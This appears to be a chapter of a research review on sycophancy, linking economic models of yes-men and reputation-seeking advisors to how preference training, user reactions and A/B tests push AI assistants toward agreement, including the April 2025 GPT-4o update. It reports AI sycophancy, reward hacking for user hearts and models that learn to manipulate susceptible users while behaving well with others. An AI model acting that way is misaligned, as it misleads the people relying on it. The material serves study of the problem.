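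Seekers can reveal a preference without stating a number. Gordon and Schweitzer's participants did so by listing more reasons for one option, and their advisors noticed the preference more often than not. This can happen without either person intending flattery, because the advisor responds to the problem as the seeker sees and explains it.

*What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two experiments with 2,109 participants. Those who thought more deeply about a decision before seeking advice were more likely to mention their preliminary conclusion, apparently because it was fresh in their minds. Forming an opinion first is usually good practice because it gives a person something independent to compare with the advice, but telling the advisor that opinion undoes some of the benefit. If people treat AI assistants the same way, the users who have thought hardest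 about a question will give the assistant the clearest indication of what they would like to hear.

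## Why paid human advisors tell clients what they already believe

An advisor who knows what a client hopes to hear can still say something else, but whether the advisor benefits from doing so depends largely on whether the client can tell good advice from bad. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1990s, first in employees who report to managers and later in newspapers, financial advisors and other experts. In many of their models, advisors slant what they say towards the client's opinion even though clients want only the truth, because clients use that opinion to judge the advisor.

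### Employees who report to a manager

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge their workers subjectively. Suppose a manager asks an employee to estimate how many units of a new product will sell. The manager can't see how hard the employee works and may never learn the right answer, but has a rough opinion. One solution is to pay the employee more the closer the estimate comes to that opinion. This encourages work, because a careful estimate will usually be nearer the truth, and therefore nearer the opinion of a manager who knows something about the subject. But the employee can also earn the bonus by finding out what the manager thinks and reporting that.

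For example, the employee's research points to sales of 500 units a week, and office gossip suggests that the manager expects 800. Assume that the research, the manager's opinion and the gossip each introduce an independent error of the same variance. The employee's best estimate of sales is then 600, because the research is a better guide to sales than the gossip is. But the gossip is a better guide to the manager's opinion, which the employee estimates at 700, so an employee who wants the bonus will report 700.

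If the manager does expect 800 and averages that with the figure in the report, the result is 750. If the employee had reported only the research, the average would have been 650. The manager paid for new information, but most of the report is the manager's own opinion.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. The pressure to conform also tends to make firms centralise decisions. Prendergast and Topel consider supervisors who reward their favourites in *Favoritism in Organizations*. These supervisors can become yes-men too if firms check their decisions directly, so firms may prefer flatter pay and bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards.

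The conflict between effort and honesty may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, prove that a well-designed contract can make an employee both work hard and report truthfully. This helps firms that can write such contracts, but patients and newspaper readers have no comparable way to set an advisor's pay.

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a different objection. A manager in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the report is in, yet managers with yes-men usually make their opinions known. Hanson suggests that these managers want to show dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The post offers no data for either explanation, but the second would mean that some managers want agreement more than information.

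### Sources with a reputation to protect

Advisors need clients to come back, so they have a reason to look competent. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show in *Media Bias and Reputation* that this can be enough to produce slanted advice, even if the advisor, like most, gets no bonus for agreeing with the client. They wrote about news organisations, but the reasoning applies to any advisor whose clients can't easily check the advice.

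Suppose a client thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and consults a source that is equally likely to be always right or to be flipping a coin. From the client's point of view, a source that is always right has an 80% chance of confirming the claim, and a coin-flipper has a 50% chance. If the source confirms the claim, the client should now believe that it is always right with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If the source contradicts the claim, that probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

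The client has reasoned correctly in both cases. But if a perfect source honestly reports that the claim is false, its reputation falls from 50% to 29%.

Survey results fit this reasoning. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2002 poll in which nearly 30% of self-described conservatives, but fewer than 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% for conservatives and over 35% for liberals. But people who just enjoy hearing their own side would answer the same way, so the poll results are consistent with both explanations.

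In the full model, a source is either perfect or ordinary, and it knows which. Suppose an ordinary source's evidence is right 90% of the time and clients again think each claim is 80% likely to be true. Out of 100 claims, clients expect a perfect source to confirm 80. An ordinary source that reported honestly would confirm only 74 (72 true and 2 false). To avoid looking ordinary, it has to confirm 6 of the 26 claims that its evidence contradicts, which lowers its accuracy from 90% to about 88%.

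The slant goes no further than this because, if ordinary sources contradicted clients even less often, clients would take a contradiction as a sign of a perfect source, and ordinary sources would gain by contradicting them more often.

Slanting helps ordinary sources' reputations by making them harder to tell from perfect ones, but the gain is small when perfect sources are rare. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that in that case, if the slant is not negligible, a rule forcing every source to report honestly would leave clients no worse off and sources better off, because clients would pay more for honest reports. Without such a rule, a source that promises to be honest still gains by slanting a report that nobody can check.

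Some sources slant simply to keep their audience's goodwill. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote Jessie Daniel Ames, who wrote in 1938 that newspaper editors in the American South personally opposed lynching but deferred in print to the readers they depended on for revenue. An editor who told those readers that lynching was wrong would probably have lost their goodwill even if they had thought the editor well informed.

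### When the truth comes out

The calculation changes if the client may learn the truth later. A perfect source is never wrong, so one mistake rules it out. The table continues the example of the perfect source and the coin-flipper, and shows the probability the client should assign to the source being perfect.

| | Client never learns the truth | Claim turns out true | Claim turns out false |
|---|---|---|---|
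| Source confirmed the claim | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| Source contradicted the claim | 29% | 0% | 67% |

Suppose strong evidence against the claim leaves a source 90% sure that the client is wrong. If the client takes the source's reports at face value and the source wants the best reputation on average, the source should contradict the client when the truth has more than about a 38% chance of coming out. If the source is only 70% sure, that chance has to be above about 55%.

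Gentzkow and Shapiro prove a general version of this result. Every source reports honestly when the probability of feedback is above some threshold. Below that threshold, sources slant their reports more as feedback becomes less likely and as clients' beliefs become stronger. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants mostly abandoned the agreeable advisor once they had seen the right answers, as the clients in this model would.

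The evidence from real advisors fits the theory but doesn't test it closely. When American weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Weather also differs from politics because people plan their day around it, so Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at sports predictions too, where emotions run high and most readers have little at stake. Compared with the betting odds, the New York Times's sports editors showed no general favouritism towards the city's two football teams from 1994 to 2000. They picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often.

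Stock analysts make more optimistic forecasts for companies with volatile earnings. This may be because volatility makes a bad forecast harder to recognise. The researcher who reported the pattern thought the analysts were trying to stay on good terms with the companies they covered, and both explanations could be right.

Feedback can also fail when the client's belief is very strong. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts shade their reports towards the client's belief even though everyone later learns the truth. They do this to reduce the risk of being caught in an error. Suppose the client is again 80% sure of a claim, the expert starts from the same belief, and the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time. If that evidence contradicts the claim, the claim is still 63% likely to be true. An expert who has to answer yes or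 no will look better on average by saying yes, and the client will never hear about the contrary evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro exclude this case by assuming that a source's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the initial belief. Weather forecasters can avoid the problem by reporting probabilities, which lets them lower a forecast from 80% to 63% without contradicting anyone.

### When competition helps

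A rival can give clients feedback they would otherwise lack. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, one news organisation reports a story first, and others then find out what happened and report it honestly because they have their own reputations to protect. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to see one of these later reports, so slanting the story is riskier for the first organisation.

This works only if the rivals are independent and can find out the truth, and if the first organisation's readers hear the rivals' reports. When one owner controls all the outlets and readers judge them together, the outlets confirm one another's stories, so adding more outlets makes no difference. A rival that mainly wants to damage a competitor may lie about that competitor unless readers can verify the correction.

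Competition can also split clients between sources that slant in opposite directions. Suppose half the clients are 80% sure a claim is true, half are 80% sure it is false, and each client consults only one source. Two sources have evidence that is right 90% of the time, and each slants its reports towards a different group's belief, as the ordinary source did earlier. Clients expect the source that leans their way to be right about 88% of the time and the other about 74%, so they stay with their own side's source, even though an honest one would be right 90% of the time. Because both groups stay, neither source has a reason to stop slanting.

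But the split is only one possible outcome. A source with equal numbers of clients from both groups has no reason to slant, because any report that raises its reputation with one group lowers it with the other. So the market could instead settle on honest sources that both groups use.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the effect of competition on local television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election. They measured how far stations in 58 markets departed from giving George W. Bush and Al Gore equal speaking time. Imbalance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for each additional station with local news, and the relationship held after they controlled for region, population and income. However, the number of stations explained only about 8% of the variation between markets. Equal speaking time is also only a measure of balance, and a station can give both candidates equal time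 without telling viewers anything they don't want to hear.

All these results assume that clients care only about accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro contrast their model with an earlier one in which readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In that model, competition makes sources follow their readers' beliefs more closely, because a source that tells readers something unwelcome loses them to one that doesn't.

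Clients who can walk away may get slanted advice even from someone who mostly shares their goals. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an advisor who recommends one of several projects to a client who can reject them all. The two rank the projects the same way, but the advisor ignores what the client gains by doing nothing. If doing nothing is moderately attractive, the advisor will sometimes recommend a project the client is more likely to accept, even when both would be better off with a different one. For instance, an architect might propose a conventional house because the client would probably reject a better but stranger design and not build at all.

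### An undercover test of financial advisors

Financial advice is likely to be slanted because clients can rarely tell whether it was good. Results take years to appear and depend heavily on luck. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar had trained auditors pose as ordinary clients of financial advisors. Some auditors presented portfolios that reflected a mistake profitable for advisors, which was chasing returns by buying whatever had recently risen. Others presented portfolios that went against the advisors' interests, such as one holding stock in the client's employer, or a well-diversified one of index funds with very low fees.

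The advisors generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the advisors. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

A wish to please clients can't explain that last result, because those clients already had a sensible plan and the advisors argued against it. The advisors seem to have agreed with clients only when agreeing was profitable. Unlike yes-men, who depend only on their boss's approval, these advisors also had a financial interest in what the client bought. An advisor's disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the advice is independent.

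ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from a behavioural research organisation that worked on the audit, puts the cost of conflicts of interest in the US investment industry at $17 billion a year, with individual investors' returns averaging 1% lower.

### Why some advisors contradict their clients

Concern for reputation can also make advisors disagree too much. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) notes that in theories of reputation, advisors usually slant their advice towards what the client believes, but it cites models by Prendergast and Stole (1996) and by Levy (2004) in which people exaggerate their differences from the prevailing view. An advisor who only repeats what everyone thinks doesn't show that they know anything more, so one who wants to look talented may contradict the client without good evidence. In the 2026 paper's own model, real experts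 tell the truth and even quacks don't necessarily pander.

A long relationship between advisor and client doesn't guarantee candour. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, sources care about their reputation because they want future business. This encourages them to slant advice toward what clients already believe when clients can't check it, and to be honest when they can. An accountant whose client will soon receive a large tax bill has good reason to warn them, but a career counsellor may keep a client for years without either of them finding out whether the advice was right.

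Licensing could help by making ordinary advisors more accurate, which gives them less reason to suppress contrary findings. If the ordinary source in the earlier example were right 95% of the time instead of 90%, it would suppress about 13% of its contrary findings instead of 23%. A licence that only restricts who may practise would not have this effect.

Legal liability, like feedback, gives advisors more to lose when bad advice comes to light, but only if a court can recognise the advice as bad. When ideas42 published its brief, US law already required brokers to give "suitable" advice, a standard ideas42 called vague. An advisor who endorses a client's poor choice can often argue that it was suitable, and a client who got the answer they wanted may never think to complain.

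## How user approval shapes an assistant

An AI assistant can become flattering without its developer intending it and without any motive of its own, unlike a human advisor, who usually has something to gain from flattering a client. This can happen because developers adjust assistants using records of what people liked.

People's approval reaches an assistant by four routes.

| Route | Who judges | When | Do they know the right answer? |
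|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | Raters working for the developer | During training, after reading two replies | Rarely, unless they look it up |
| Thumbs-up and other reactions | The few users who click | Usually moments after the reply | Rarely |
| A/B tests | A sample of users, whose behaviour the company tallies | In a trial before full release | Sometimes, but the tallies don't record it |
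| Switching products | Subscribers and business buyers | Over months | More often, especially for work they can test |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on comparisons made by paid raters. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these picks, then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Thumbs-up data can feed a reward model in the same way, but those ratings come from the person who asked the question, who may well have a stake in the answer.

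An A/B test gives different versions of the assistant to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. The test doesn't train the model, but it helps developers decide which version everyone gets. Users can also influence assistants by switching to another one, though this is the slowest route. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users rate assistants, cites a prediction that customers may find it easy to switch between AI models.

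Raters, people who click and people in A/B tests are therefore mostly in the same position as Jaquiery and Yeung's participants who got no feedback. Those participants liked advisors who agreed with them and barely noticed how accurate the advisors were.

### How training amplifies a mild preference

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score and assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

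P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare replies that agree with a user's mistake against replies that correct it, and prefer the agreeing ones 60% of the time. The difference in score that fits this result is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of agreeing therefore grow by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in score between agreeing and disagreeing replies. If e^gap is 1.5 and τ is 0.1, that factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. An assistant that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time.

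The table shows the result for other values, again starting from 50%.

| How often agreeing replies win | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 57% | 69% |
| 56% | 56% | 69% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the assistant agrees exactly as often as raters preferred it to. With a weaker penalty, it agrees more often than that, because training maximizes the score rather than matching the raters' split. The 40% of comparisons that went the other way affect only the size of the gap.

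Developers can also generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user, half correct the user, and every reply that agrees scores slightly higher than every reply that corrects. The best of four will then agree with the user 94% of the time, however small the gap in scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum, neither of which happens in practice. The example above also assumes that all agreeing replies get the same score and all corrections get a different one.

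If raters reward corrections more than agreement, the same arithmetic makes the assistant less sycophantic. Amplification produces little sycophancy if the starting model almost never agrees with mistakes. An assistant that agrees with them 0.1% of the time would do so only about 5% of the time after a 58-fold increase in the odds.

Winning most comparisons isn't always enough for training to increase agreement, either. Suppose 85% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 15% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins just over half of all comparisons, but its average score is lower than a correction's, so very light training would make agreement slightly less common. Stronger training would make the bad agreeing replies rare and the rest more common. With τ = 0.1, the assistant would end up agreeing 98% of the time.

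### What raters reward

The 60% in this example is close to what researchers find in real comparisons, although much of the agreement that raters prefer is justified.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out the first detailed analysis of whether human raters favor replies that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

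Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on hard questions.

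In a newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They applied an automated grader to three sets of human comparisons and recorded whether the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the other.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
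|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. When the user's claim was wrong, the results varied by dataset. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but was slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment.

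The differences may come from who was judging. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on replies to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt will tend to mark down a reply that corrects it. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings should encourage more sycophancy than training on paid comparisons.

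A reward model may learn to favor agreement in general even if raters reward it only when it is justified. This can happen when users in the training data are often correct, so the replies raters prefer often agree with them.

### How much preference training adds

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies (best-of-N selection), sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, where corrections scored higher, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions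 and less on others.

Earlier results were mixed in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting replies with the Claude 2 reward model made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, while reinforcement learning made its feedback on users' arguments more biased. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that training Starling-LM against its reward model only slightly changed how much it slanted its feedback on poems.

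The most serious challenge to the theory is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026), a study of three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The usual stages are pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training. The researchers tested whether each copy abandoned right answers under pressure, agreed with users' stated opinions, and validated users in personal dilemmas.

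Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On every test, the models' sycophancy scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was in Tülu 3, which went from siding with users' opinions 85% of the time to 92%, a doubling of the odds and far less than a 58-fold increase.

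The most surprising result, which the study doesn't explain, came from the model OLMo 3. Its rate of siding with users' opinions rose by 2 percentage points during preference training and then by 12 more, to 93.5%, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program can verify.

These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations used for fine-tuning, and they may have passed on their raters' preferences. The preferred replies in the comparison data also activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected ones did, as the theory predicts. And a model that already agrees 92% of the time can't agree much more often. But the study does show that the calculation describes what training could do if developers optimized heavily for one signal, and that these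 developers did not come close to doing so.

Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a language model to write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, a small model trained on instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on instructions that played them down. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

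### Training on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account from Meta of training on reactions from real users. People can attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's chatbot, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on users.

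| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant also said goodbye too early, sometimes repeatedly, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

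Han and colleagues found that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and that it gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom liked them. They did not measure sycophancy. There is also a commercial reason to pursue hearts. New users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, although this is a correlation and happy users may do both.

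The harm may also be hard to see in results averaged across users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

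On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users lavishly, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

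OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because the evaluations and A/B results were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

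The A/B tests were a weak check on this update in particular, because the company judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would score well on that measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that there was no easy fix.

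OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder, summarising a later New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the version, known internally as "HH", sycophantic, and that management approved it anyway because users in the A/B tests came back more often. The two accounts may refer to different testers, but at least one of them is incomplete.

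The trouble began before the April update. In March, OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The case is strong evidence that approval in an A/B test can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the fault, because several things changed at once and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a general effect in a controlled test of 14 models. When they gave the models a short profile of an invented user just before a message designed to invite agreement, inappropriate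 agreement rose in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average.

### After the reversal

The version OpenAI restored was itself a product of user approval. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers therefore kept using the method, despite warnings from some staff.

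OpenAI deliberately made its next main model, GPT-5, less agreeable. VentureBeat reports that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, and that the new model was less effusive and used fewer emoji. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, including some who had come to depend on the older model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

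The protests don't prove that these users wanted flattery. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and users lost a familiar style of conversation overnight. The protesters were also not a random sample of users. But a developer looking for a lesson about customers will see that it made its assistant less sycophantic and then had to bring the old one back.

Commercial pressure grew in December 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo as Google's competing assistant gained ground. He called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. The Journal reports that he also referred to user signals like those behind GPT-4o.

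### What pushes the other way

Business customers probably do the most to offset the pressure to please users. A company that pays for a coding assistant can test the code by running it, and the person who signs the contract is often not the person the assistant flatters. These customers have also become more important to developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales. Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* describes OpenAI's plan to focus more on the same customers.

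But businesses also buy assistants for strategy, hiring and marketing, where results are slow to appear and hard to interpret. A manager who wants support for a plan can get it from an assistant as easily as from a yes-man.

Flattery hurts an assistant's reputation when people notice it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because its flattery was so blatant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions, found that some who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. Milder flattery is less likely to provoke this reaction, and some people will choose it, knowingly or not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6% then chose the sycophantic one.

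Users who leave because flattery disgusts them can also distort the data. Their thumbs-down ratings stop, and the remaining ratings come from people who mind flattery less.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can reward an assistant without relying on anyone's approval. A program that fails its tests scores badly however pleasantly the assistant presents it. This should discourage the assistant from endorsing a user's bug, but the reward doesn't cover how it responds to the user's opinions or plans. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most during training on checkable answers, so a developer can't assume that an assistant that has learned to be strict about code will be candid about anything else.

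## Whether users prefer assistants that agree with them

User approval can make assistants more sycophantic only if users approve of sycophancy. From 2024 to 2026, several research groups tested whether users approve by giving them assistants that agreed with them to different degrees. Some found that people clearly preferred the assistant that agreed more, while others found no preference or a slight dislike.

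The results depend heavily on what the sycophantic assistant is compared with. People may prefer it to one that criticises them without preferring it to an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees with them a good deal. Researchers also use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, and someone might welcome one and dislike another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the word can mean agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much or holding back criticism.

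### Compared with an assistant that disapproves

The best-known evidence that users prefer assistants that agree with them comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, forum users had judged that the person had. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot.

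Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the live conversations, willingness to return differed by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

These results could mean that people like affirmation, or just that they dislike a chatbot telling them off. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they had no neutral chatbot, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval.

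The affirming chatbot in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues had measured how often models do this by giving 11 of them 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The live experiment therefore shows that people prefer something close to an ordinary assistant over an unusually stern one.

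*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in conversations about politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people consistently preferred and chose chatbots that validated their views over ones that challenged them. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds to take a side.

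According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots in the last of these experiments gave facts about the topic, while others only validated participants or disagreed with them. Enjoyment depended mainly on the validation, so participants seem to have liked the support more than the arguments for their side.

### Compared with a neutral assistant

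Ordinary chatbots tend to affirm users, which makes a neutral assistant hard to build. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built one in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without instructions about whether to agree, and a second request to a language model then removed any validating language. They compared this version with a sycophantic one and a "challenging" one that questioned the user's reasoning.

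In one of the paper's five studies, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and had a short conversation about it with each of the three versions, labeled only as Models A, B and C. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The preference did not depend on the topic or on which version people tried first.

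The sycophantic version got about 55% of the votes, clearly more than the third expected if participants had picked at random. But the other two versions split the votes of people who did not want to be flattered. If all of those people would have accepted either alternative, the sycophantic version would have led a single rival by only about 10 points. A developer who looked only at which version won would miss that nearly half of these users chose another one.

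People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so at least some people recognised the trade-off and chose candour.

Another of the studies tested the same distinction by having 391 people each talk to either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated it about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and almost three quarters of a standard deviation higher for esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths). The two groups' ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ detectably.

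Ibrahim and colleagues asked a separate group what they wanted from advice. Participants said emotional and esteem support mattered much more from a close friend or relative than from an AI system, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. People may therefore choose an assistant for qualities they don't expect to want from one, much as aspiring singers underestimated how much a coach's enthusiasm would influence them.

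### Compared with an ordinary assistant

Developers may be more interested in whether users want more agreement than an assistant already gives them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. These included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money and how much tax a household would owe.

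Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some of their decisions with no chat, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each conversation lasted two and a half to four minutes.

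The extra instruction made the chatbot more sycophantic. On average, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. It was also more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks.

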